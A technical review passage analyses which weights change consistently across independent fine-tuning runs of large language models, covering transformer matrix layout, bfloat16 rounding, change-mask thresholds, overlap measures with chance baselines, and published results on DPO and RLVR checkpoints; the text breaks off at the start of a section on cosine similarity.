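# Which parameters change consistently across independent fine-tuning runs of large language models

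## What fine-tuning changes, and why separate runs can be compared weight by weight

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a long first round called pretraining. A developer takes a pretrained large language model and adjusts its weights (the numbers that training changes) using a smaller body of data, so that it follows instructions or solves mathematics problems, for example. Many teams fine-tune their own copies of the same released model. Since 2025, researchers have been subtracting the starting weights from those of such copies to see which ones changed. The sets of changed weights overlap more than they would by chance, even when the runs used different data and different training algorithms, and in some matrices they form visible stripes. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the disagreement depends a good deal on how a language model's weights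 are arranged and how training changes them.

### The matrices in a transformer block

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of blocks that share a design but not their weights. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model carries a list of numbers from block to block. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all layers pass information to each other. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both layers use matrix multiplication to take their input from the residual stream, and again to produce the result they add back to it.

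Attention moves information between tokens. Several heads work in parallel, and each uses four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose match determines how strongly one token draws on another. The value matrix computes the information to move, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

The MLP works on one token at a time. Its usual form today is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists for Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, and which has three matrices:

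$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones to nearly zero. Each entry of the vector inside the large brackets is one neuron.

According to the documentation for the *Linear* layer in PyTorch, a widely used software library, a weight matrix has one row per output and one column per input. Output $i$ is then $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so row $i$ contains the weights used to compute output $i$, and column $j$ contains the weights that multiply input $j$. A neuron's weights are therefore one row of the gate matrix, the same row of the up matrix, and the matching column of the down matrix. A head's weights are a band of neighbouring rows in the query, key and value matrices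 and a band of columns in the output matrix.

For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 12 query heads but only 2 key heads and 2 value heads, so six query heads share each key head and value head (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The widths below follow from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

| Matrix | Rows × columns | One row is | One column is |
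|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,536 × 1,536 | one dimension of one head's query | one residual-stream dimension |
| Key | 256 × 1,536 | one dimension of a shared key | one residual-stream dimension |
| Value | 256 × 1,536 | one dimension of a shared value | one residual-stream dimension |
| Output | 1,536 × 1,536 | one residual-stream dimension | one dimension of one head's result |
| Gate, up | 8,960 × 1,536 each | one neuron | one residual-stream dimension |
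| Down | 1,536 × 8,960 | one residual-stream dimension | one neuron |

That comes to about 46.8 million entries per block, 88% of them in the MLP. The model has 28 blocks. Some papers, including *Prox*, write these matrices transposed, so a stripe along a row here would be a stripe down a column in those papers.

A coordinate is a single entry in a weight matrix, identified by layer, matrix, row and column. The update is the final weights minus the base weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{final}} - W_{\text{base}}$, where the base weights are those the run started from. The starting model has often already been fine-tuned, so it is not always a raw pretrained model.

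Fine-tuning changes nearly all of a model's weight matrices, so it is more informative to ask which coordinates inside each matrix move. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that 2 of 339 tensors (stored arrays of weights) were byte-identical in Qwen2.5-7B, both of them small bias vectors, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The changes were small, however. Across eight such pairs, the average size of the update, measured as the root of its summed squares, ranged from 0.6% to 15.6% of the size of the base weights. Reinforcement learning can change weights far less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model produced an update about 0.001% the size of the weights.

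### The training methods and the optimizer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each step raises the probability of the example's next token, whether or not the model would have written a similar answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't generate answers during training.

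In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise in its own training runs. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's mean reward and standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, the model learns nothing from that prompt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the explicit penalty for drifting away from a reference model and relies on clipping, which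 limits how far a batch of answers can change the probability of any token.

Researchers differ on which methods they call reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) include DPO, so their results for "RL" cover more than RLVR.

All of these methods produce a gradient, the slope of the training objective with respect to each weight, and an optimizer turns gradients into steps. The usual optimizer is Adam. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it moves the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because the denominator grows with the gradients, their overall scale largely cancels. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding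 and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the typical step in stable training near $\eta$. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.001 both move by roughly a millionth per step, which is 0.001% of the first and 0.1% of the second.

### Why a coordinate means the same thing in two runs

Comparing row 40, column 7 of a query matrix across two runs makes sense only if that entry plays the same role in both. In models trained from scratch, it generally doesn't. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, by moving their gate rows, up rows and down columns together, doesn't change the function the block computes. The 8,960 neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B have 8,960! possible orderings, a number with more than 31,000 digits, and random initialization picks one arbitrarily. Attention heads can also be reordered,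 and the value vectors within a head can change basis if the output matrix compensates. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) therefore permutes the units of separately trained networks before merging them. For transformers, the alignment procedure in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also rotates the entire residual stream.

Runs from the same base weights start with the same numbering of neurons and attention heads, and a small update is unlikely to change it. Wang tested this on one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The MLP weights of the base and instruction-tuned models had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). Wang then shuffled the base model's neurons at random, which left the block's output unchanged up to rounding error, and the similarity fell to about 0.002. Shuffling attention heads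 in three models lowered the similarity from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. The high similarity before shuffling rules out post-training having reordered the neurons, which is what one needs to know to compare the models coordinate by coordinate, but it shows little else because any small update guarantees it.

The correspondence weakens with enough training. After long continued pretraining, the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 had similarities of only about 0.5 to 0.75 with their base. That is still far above the shuffled case, so most neurons probably kept their places. In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) used two separately instruction-tuned branches of one Llama base. They took the update that had given a descendant of one branch its reasoning skill and added it to the other branch. Without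 alignment, the result averaged 63.3% on six reasoning benchmarks. Aligning neurons and heads first raised that to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on the method, so nearly all of the transfer worked with the inherited numbering alone.

Starting from the same base model is not enough to make runs comparable weight by weight if the training method introduces its own random coordinates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each base matrix and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, with $A$ initialized randomly. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) fits such adapters to predict brain activity. Updates from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions correlated at 0.93. Differences between the weights of LoRA runs are therefore weak evidence that the runs learned different things. Full fine-tuning, which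 can change every weight, has no randomly initialized matrix like $A$.

A subtler limit is that where a run changes its weights depends partly on the particular weights the base model uses to compute its function, as well as on the function itself. Multiplying one neuron's up row by 10 and dividing its down column by 10 leaves the function the same, but the derivation in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the gradients on the two scale in opposite directions.

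### What can differ between runs

Independent runs start from the same base weights and differ in seed, data, algorithm or several of these. The seed determines a run's random choices. In older work on BERT, an early pretrained language model, these included the initial values of newly added weights. Full fine-tuning of a current language model usually adds no weights, so the seed controls only the order of the data and, in RLVR, the sampling of the model's answers.

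If two runs that differ only in seed change the same coordinates, then random ordering and sampling do not determine which coordinates change, though the training data still might. Comparing runs across datasets tests this and helps show whether the starting model matters more than the data. Comparing runs across algorithms tests whether the agreement holds for fine-tuning in general or only for one training objective. These comparisons can give different results. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), updates to a small model shared far less of their direction across datasets than across seeds.

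The two studies at the centre of the debate vary different things between runs. Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the seed in one comparison and only the data in another, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They also changed seed, data and algorithm together, starting from a different model with 7 billion parameters, but did not change the algorithm alone. Zhu and colleagues used five public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that different RLVR projects had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so data, algorithm and training length all vary. They describe the data as disjoint, but their list of models gives the same mixed source for two of the five.

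### From lottery tickets to two rival readings

The idea that a small part of a network might account for most of its learning predates this debate. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a dense network contains sparse subnetworks that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. They looked for these subnetworks by pruning (deleting) weights in networks trained from scratch.

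In May 2025 Mukherjee and colleagues reported a similar result without pruning. In public checkpoints trained with a range of reinforcement learning methods, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights had not visibly changed, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed subnetworks also overlapped across seeds, data and algorithms, which they took as a sign of partly transferable structure in the pretrained model. They attributed the small number of changes mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning text to which the model already gives high probability.

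In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues studied where weights change rather than how many, and found that the changes form stripes. They argued that the scarcity of changes is a by-product of a more basic bias toward certain regions, which comes from the pretrained model.

One interpretation is that the pretrained weights steer fine-tuning. After pretraining, some changes to each matrix disturb the model's behaviour a lot and others very little. Reinforcement learning takes small steps, so it ends up making the changes that disturb behaviour little. On this view, separate runs tend to change the same parameters because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

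Rounding could explain why independent runs change the same weights, without any appeal to the loss landscape. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gaps between representable values are wider for larger numbers. The Adam optimizer updates most weights by similar amounts, so an update that changes a small weight can be lost to rounding in a large one. Every run from a given base model starts with the same small weights, so the runs would agree on which weights changed even if nothing else about training made them agree. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value after it.

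Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes, but they treat it as an amplifier rather than the whole cause, because the training software keeps the optimizer's records in 32 bits and so doesn't lose tiny updates. Miahi and Belilovsky agree about the 32-bit records but note that the model still computes with the 16-bit copy. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Miahi and Belilovsky compare one step with the next, while Zhu and colleagues compare the start of a run with its end, by which time many small updates may have added up.

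Both explanations trace the agreement to the base weights and predict more overlap than a random choice of coordinates would give, so overlap above chance can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for weights of equal size. If rounding explains everything, the sets of these weights that change in two runs should overlap no more than chance, whereas steering predicts that some overlap above chance remains.

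## How to measure which weights changed and whether runs agree

To test whether runs agree, a researcher compares the base weights with the final weights of each run and records which weights changed in a change mask, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix. The researcher then measures how much the masks from different runs overlap and compares the result with the overlap of random masks. Published figures for the share of weights that changed range from 0% to 98%, mostly because studies use different rules for what counts as "changed" and compare different files.

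### Rules for "changed"

Mukherjee and colleagues count two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. They say this allows for limited numerical precision, and note that PyTorch uses the same default tolerance when it checks gradients.

Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, because the spacing between bfloat16 values grows with the size of the number. Neighbouring values are 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, but only about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ apart near one millionth. The fixed rule counts a change from 1,024.001 to 1,024.002 because the difference is a hundred times the tolerance, even though both numbers round to 1,024 in bfloat16. It also counts a weight as unchanged when it doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a move of about 134 times the local spacing.

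In practice only the second error matters much. The first requires numbers held at a higher precision than bfloat16, because once both are stored in that format their difference is zero. A matrix weight near 1,000 would also be very unusual. The second can occur in any released checkpoint. For weights larger than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than $10^{-5}$ apart, so any stored change exceeds the tolerance, but for smaller weights a real change can fall below it. The fixed rule can therefore only undercount changes in bfloat16 files, and only among small weights, which Adam's steps change most easily.

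An appendix table by Mukherjee and colleagues shows how much this matters. The rows below give the share of weights that changed, calculated from some of its figures. KTO and SimPO are preference methods related to DPO, and PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Checkpoint | Tolerance $10^{-8}$ | Tolerance $10^{-6}$ | Tolerance $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 28.2% | 26.9% | 4.0% |
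| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 40.6% | 39.7% | 10.9% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B, PPO | 47.6% | 46.8% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |

Raising the tolerance hardly affects the number of weights counted as changed in the GRPO checkpoint, but it cuts the number in the KTO checkpoint by six sevenths. The choice of tolerance can even reverse the ranking of two runs, since the PPO run changed fewer weights than the GRPO run at $10^{-5}$ and more at $10^{-8}$. The highest sparsity figures that Mukherjee and colleagues report therefore depend a good deal on the tolerance.

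Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead. A weight $w$ that ends the run as $\hat w$ counts as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

For bfloat16 values, this 0.1% tolerance amounts to an exact comparison. With 7 stored fraction bits, two different numbers always differ by at least $2^{-8}$, or 0.39%, of the larger one, so a weight passes only if its stored bits are identical. Miahi and Belilovsky apply the same rule directly by rounding the weights to bfloat16 and comparing bits. In 32-bit files, different values can be within 0.1% of each other, so it is safer to round to bfloat16 first.

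Some papers still use fixed cutoffs. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts a parameter as changed if it moved by more than $10^{-6}$. By this measure, full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed between 14.6% and 31.5% of the weights in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For weights stored in bfloat16, this cutoff can miss a change only if the weight is smaller than about 0.00024, so the figures should be closer to an exact count than they would be with a cutoff of $10^{-5}$.

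### Which files to compare

The share of weights that an exact comparison counts as changed depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after each update of a GRPO run. About 99.5% of the 32-bit weights changed per update. After conversion to lower-precision formats, 2.4% changed in FP16 (a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The share also depends on whether the comparison counts individual weights or tensors. In the same run, about 94% of tensors contained at least one bfloat16 entry that had changed.

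The share of weights that changed also depends on the time between the two checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky find more than 98% of weights unchanged even between checkpoints eight steps apart. In a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, Mukherjee and colleagues found that successive saved checkpoints differed in about 7% of weights on average, while the base and final weights differed in about 20%. Comparing independent runs calls for masks made from the base and final weights, but these masks leave out weights that changed and then changed back, which made up about another 8% in the PRIME run.

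### Why one count is 0% and another is 98%

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in its tensor. No weight moved that far in either a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-parameter model or a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter one. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning produces tiny shifts spread across the weights, and that the idea that it changes a subnetwork of 5% to 30% of them is a folk claim.

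A cutoff of one percent of a standard deviation is very large for this kind of training. If the weights in a tensor have a standard deviation of 0.02, the cutoff is 0.0002, which is twenty times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues use. The whole update to the 14-billion-parameter model was about 0.001% the size of its weights, so the cutoff was roughly a thousand times the typical movement. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the top of the range Verma recommends for models of this size, a weight needs about 200 typical Adam steps in the same direction to move 0.0002, and the whole run lasted 200 steps.

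The count of zero shows that no weight moved far. It doesn't show that the movement was diffuse, because it leaves out every movement below a high threshold. It also doesn't contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, whose subnetwork includes any weight that moved by more than $10^{-5}$, even if that movement was tiny relative to the spread of the tensor.

At the other extreme, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report that about 97.8% of parameters changed in each of three versions of Qwen3-14B, two trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. They infer that the two methods change a similar share of parameters, and that differences in behaviour must come from the training objective. They don't give the threshold they used to count a parameter as changed.

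A different threshold probably doesn't explain the figure near 98%. Zhu and colleagues measured checkpoints from the same public release that Bai and colleagues used. By exact bfloat16 comparison, they found that 31.7% of weights changed in the reinforcement learning version and 81.2% in the SFT version. Exact comparison gives the highest possible count for two bfloat16 files, because adding a tolerance can only lower it. An exact comparison at 32 bits could produce a figure near 98%, since almost every weight moves a little at that precision.

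But the rest of the table looks odd even on that assumption. The share of normalization weights (small vectors that rescale activations between layers) that changed is 55.23% in all three versions. The total size of the change differs by less than 2% between them, although the recipe sets the learning rate fifty times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning. Runs that different shouldn't produce such similar results. Bai and colleagues may have compared all three with a model other than the one training started from, perhaps the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B instead of the base model. The difference shared by all three would then be much larger than any difference between them, but this is a guess. The parameter counts are also inconsistent, because 1.44 billion changed parameters can be 97.8% of the total only if the total is 1.47 billion, about a tenth of the model. Until someone repeats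 the calculation, the 98% is weak evidence about how much reinforcement learning changes.

### Measuring the overlap of two masks

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of coordinates that changed in two runs. Mukherjee and colleagues use one-sided overlap, the share of the coordinates changed in one run that also changed in the other:

$$o_A = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad o_B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

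The two values can differ greatly when one run changed many more weights than the other. If run A changed 10% of a matrix, run B changed 40%, and 6% changed in both, then $o_A$ is 60% and $o_B$ is only 15%. If the changes in the two runs were independent, we would expect 40% of A's changed weights to have changed in B, and 10% of B's to have changed in A. Both observed values are 1.5 times their chance level, and this ratio is always the same in both directions. The two overlaps therefore provide only one measurement of agreement, and quoting only the larger one makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

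Zhu and colleagues use Jaccard overlap, which is symmetric. It divides the coordinates that changed in both runs by those that changed in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In the example, $J$ is 6/44, or about 0.14. This is low partly because A and B differ in size. Even if B contained every coordinate in A, $J$ would be only 0.25. Differences in which weights the runs changed and in how many they changed both lower Jaccard overlap, so it is easiest to interpret when the runs changed similar numbers of weights.

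### What chance predicts

The usual chance baseline assumes that each run picks its coordinates at random, with every coordinate equally likely. Let the two runs change shares $p$ and $q$ of a matrix with $n$ entries. A given coordinate changes in both runs with probability $pq$, so about $npq$ coordinates are in the intersection. The union contains $np + nq$ coordinates minus those counted twice, or $n(p + q - pq)$. Dividing one by the other gives

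$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

This is a ratio of two averages, not the average of a ratio, but the difference is negligible in a matrix with millions of entries.

If each run changed 60% of the weights, the Jaccard index expected by chance is $0.36/0.84 \approx 0.43$. Suppose the observed value is 0.58, about what Zhu and colleagues report for one query matrix. When both runs changed the same number of weights, one-sided overlap equals $2J/(1+J)$, here $1.16/1.58 \approx 0.73$. So a weight that changed in one run also changed in the other about 73% of the time, compared with 60% by chance, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A reader who saw only the Jaccard index of 0.58 could easily overestimate or underestimate the agreement.

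Statistical significance isn't a useful standard here because the matrices are so large. In a query matrix with 2.4 million entries, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44 would already be far outside the range that random choice produces at this density. Almost any shared influence on the runs, however weak, will raise the overlap above chance, so the size of the excess is what needs explaining.

With more than two runs, Zhu and colleagues compute a consensus ratio for each coordinate, the fraction of runs in which it changed. If $M^{(r)}_{ij}$ is 1 when coordinate $(i,j)$ changed in run $r$ and 0 otherwise, then over $R$ runs

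$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} M^{(r)}_{ij}.$$

Plotting these ratios as an image shows where the runs agree, which a single overlap figure can't show. The ratios also need a chance baseline. If five independent runs each change 60% of the weights, about 7.8% of weights ($0.6^5$) will change in all five by chance, and another 26% will change in exactly four. About a third of the image would therefore look like strong consensus even if the runs had nothing in common.

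| Share changed in each run | Chance one-sided overlap | Chance Jaccard | Changed in all five runs by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.24% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 | 7.8% |
| 97% | 97% | 0.94 | 86% |

### Rows, columns and better baselines

Random choice would scatter the high-consensus coordinates evenly over the matrix, so their arrangement is more informative than their number. To measure it, Zhu and colleagues average a mask along its rows or its columns. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the row-wise and column-wise change ratios are

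$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} M_{ij}, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} M_{ij}.$$

A horizontal stripe appears as a row with an unusually high or low $\rho_i$, and a vertical one as a column with an unusual $\kappa_j$. The length of the row or column determines what counts as unusual. If 60% of entries change at random, the ratio for a row of 1,536 entries has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a row at 70% is very unlikely to be an accident. The key matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 256 rows, so its column ratios vary by about 3 points at random, which makes weak vertical stripes harder to detect.

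Stripes also affect the overlap figures. If two runs each change 80% of the weights in the same half of the rows and 40% in the other half, with the changed weights randomly distributed within each row, the overall share is still 60%, but the expected Jaccard overlap rises from 0.43 to 0.50. Nearly half of the gap between 0.43 and 0.58 could therefore come from both runs changing the same rows more heavily, even if the overlap within each row is no higher than chance.

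Both sides in the debate expect more overlap than the uniform baseline gives, so a stronger test controls for a known influence and measures the agreement that remains. One version would keep the row and column ratios fixed and shuffle everything else. Another, the magnitude-matched baseline, calculates the overlap expected by chance separately for groups of base weights of similar size.

### Dense updates and top-k masks

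When nearly every weight changes, a high overlap between two runs is almost no evidence that they favour the same weights. If two runs each change 97% of the weights, at least 94% must change in both, so the Jaccard overlap has to lie between 0.94 and 1, and chance alone gives about 0.94. This is a practical problem for SFT, because between 81% and 99% of weights had changed in the three SFT checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues measured. One could instead compare the few weights that stayed the same, for which chance Jaccard would be only about 0.015, but that would measure whether the runs leave the same weights unchanged, not whether they concentrate their changes in the same places.

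The usual alternative is a top-k mask, which marks the k% of coordinates with the largest absolute change. Verma suggests masks of the top 5%, 10% or 30%, because a cutoff that selects no weights is useless for testing whether the changed weights matter. All runs then have masks of the same size, and the chance baseline is known in advance. For the top 10%, chance gives a one-sided overlap of 10% and a Jaccard overlap of 0.05, which leaves plenty of room to detect higher overlap. Equal mask sizes also make SFT and reinforcement learning comparable, even if one changed three times as many weights as the other.

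The choice of k in a top-k mask is arbitrary, so a result should hold at several values. A mask of the top 10% always contains 10% of the weights, even if weights on either side of the cutoff moved by almost the same amount. If fewer than k% of the weights changed, unchanged weights, all tied at zero, fill the rest of the mask. Ranking weights across the whole model, rather than within each matrix, can fill most of the mask with weights from the matrices that had the largest updates.

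Ranking weights by absolute change in bfloat16 files introduces a less obvious bias toward large weights. The smallest visible change to a weight of 0.1 is 64 times the smallest visible change to a weight of 0.001. A large weight that has crossed one rounding boundary can therefore outrank a small one that has crossed dozens, even if training moved both by the same amount before rounding. Ranking by relative change instead favors weights near zero. In *TopoTuner*, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B moved 14.6% of weights past the cutoff, yet the average relative change over all weights was 12.6%. Only very large proportional changes to tiny weights could plausibly produce that average. The best remedy is to rank changes in the 32-bit weights, but most public checkpoints don't include them.

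Every kind of mask also discards the sign of the change. Two runs could have identical masks but move every weight in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of the two updates would then be negative. The measure of direction in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* would not detect the reversal, because it compares the subspaces spanned by the main directions of the two updates, and reversing an update doesn't change its subspace.

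## How far independent runs agree, in place and in direction

Two published experiments compare change masks from runs that share a starting model. In both, the masks overlap well above chance but are far from identical. Masks show which weights changed but not in which direction, and the evidence on direction is more mixed. The cosine similarity between two updates to the same starting model ranges from nearly 1 to slightly below zero, depending on the method, the data and the seed.

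### Changing the seed, the data and the algorithm

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained with SFT. The runs differed only in their seeds, 42 and 123, and each made one pass through the data in batches of 32. To compare datasets, they kept DPO and the starting model but replaced the Tulu preference data with model-written answers to mathematics problems, originally collected for PRIME, and paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. To vary everything except the starting model, they trained Eurus-2-7B-SFT with DPO and compared the result with the public PRIME checkpoint, which started from the same weights.

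| What differed | Share changed in each run | One-sided overlap | Chance | Ratio to chance | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| Data | 36.7% (Tulu) and 14.6% (PRIME answers) | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 1.83 | 2.7 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% (DPO) and 23.0% (PRIME) | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 2.57 | 4.3 |

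The seed comparison is the easiest to interpret because both masks are the same size. A weight that changed under one seed had a 60.5% chance of changing under the other, compared with 23% for a weight that stayed the same. So the base weights, the data or both influence which weights change, but about 40% of the weights in each mask are missing from the other, even though the two runs used the same data and algorithm.

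The ratio rises down the table as more of the training differs, but ratios in different rows are not comparable, so the rise does not show that runs agree more when they have less in common. The ratio is highest when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one, where it equals 1 divided by the share of weights changed in the larger mask. The PRIME and DPO runs changed fewer weights, so their ratio had a higher maximum.

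Other reasonable measures rank the three comparisons in different orders. The overlap covers 38% of the distance from chance to the highest possible overlap for the seed pair, 48% for the data pair and 47% for the pair in which everything differed. The correlation between the two masks (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are independent) is 0.38, 0.26 and 0.33, respectively. Correlation is lower when the masks differ in size, which affects the data pair most. These figures therefore don't establish whether the data or the seed matters more.

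Sparse and dense masks aren't comparable even after adjusting for the highest possible overlap ratio. Suppose a tenth of the weights change easily and the rest don't. Two short runs each change 80% of the easy weights and 5% of the others (12.5% of the matrix), while two long runs each change 95% of the easy weights and 30% of the others (36.5% of the matrix). If the changes are otherwise random, the short runs overlap 4.2 times as much as expected under the uniform baseline and the long runs only 1.3 times as much, although the same weights are easy in both cases. A run that changes few weights will mostly change the easy ones, whatever makes them easy.

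How many weights a run changes depends on more than the starting model and the method. The public Tulu DPO checkpoint started from the same SFT model and changed 18.6% of weights, counted by the same rule, about half as many as Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO run on the Tulu data. The experiment has only one pair of runs per row, so we can't tell how much the overlap would vary with other seeds. Both the seed pair and the data pair used DPO on fixed data, so they are not evidence about two RLVR runs that differ only in seed, where the model's sampled answers would also differ.

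Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that one could find the mask with an algorithm that needs less compute, such as DPO, and reuse it for one that needs more, such as PPO. In their own comparison, the DPO mask contained only 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed, so reusing it for PRIME would have frozen the other two thirds.

### Five public RLVR checkpoints

The five checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues compared, all trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, changed between 46% and 64% of the weights.

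| Checkpoint | Algorithm | Data | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | Mathematics | 46.2% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | Code | 54.5% |
| Archer-Code-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 47.5% |
| ProRL | GRPO | Mixed | 61.6% |
| ProRL-v2 | REINFORCE++ | Mixed | 63.7% |

For each matrix in block 13, one of the model's 28 blocks, Zhu and colleagues report the Jaccard overlap averaged over all ten pairs of the five checkpoints. The last two columns below give their figures converted to one-sided overlap. These values are approximate because the conversion treats both runs in a pair as if they had changed the same share of the matrix.

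| Matrix | Jaccard | Chance Jaccard | One-sided overlap | Chance one-sided overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 73% | 60% |
| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 73% | 58% |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 75% | 64% |
| Output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 71% | 54% |
| Gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 73% | 61% |
| Up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 73% | 61% |
| Down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 74% | 62% |

The value matrix has the highest overlap and the output matrix the lowest, but the order reverses when they are compared with the overlap expected by chance. The output matrix exceeds its chance level by 0.18 and the value matrix by 0.13. The runs changed more of the value matrix, which raises its overlap whether or not they tend to change the same weights.

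These Jaccard values are also higher than those from the DPO experiment, where the seed pair works out at 0.43 against 0.22 by chance. Most of the difference comes from how many weights changed. In block 13 the one-sided overlap is between 31% and 37% of the way from chance to complete agreement, slightly below the 38% for the DPO seed pair. The two experiments therefore found similar agreement, despite using different models, algorithms and rules for what counts as changed. The five checkpoints could not have reached a Jaccard overlap of 1, because they changed different numbers of weights. If the shares of weights changed in block 13 match those for the whole model, the average overlap could be at most about 0.84.

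Several of the five runs have a lot in common. Four used GRPO. Two trained on code, and the mixed data listed for both ProRL and ProRL-v2 also includes mathematics and code. Judging by the names, ProRL-v2 may have continued from ProRL's weights. If it did, their masks would share all the changes from ProRL that survived, and the two runs would not be independent.

That would affect only one of the ten pairs, so we can bound its effect on the average. Given how many weights each changed, ProRL and ProRL-v2 could have a Jaccard overlap of at most about 0.97. If they reached that in the query matrix, the other nine pairs would still need to average 0.54 to produce the reported average of 0.58. Chance would give about 0.43, so the agreement would be weaker but wouldn't disappear. In the value matrix, where overlap exceeds chance by the least, the other nine pairs would average 0.56, compared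 with about 0.47 by chance.

A more serious limitation is that the table covers only block 13 of the model's 28 blocks. Runs could agree more or less in blocks near the input or output, and the average over all blocks might be different.

### Measuring whether weights move the same way

To compare the direction of two updates, researchers most often use cosine similarity. Treating each update as one long list of numbers, it is

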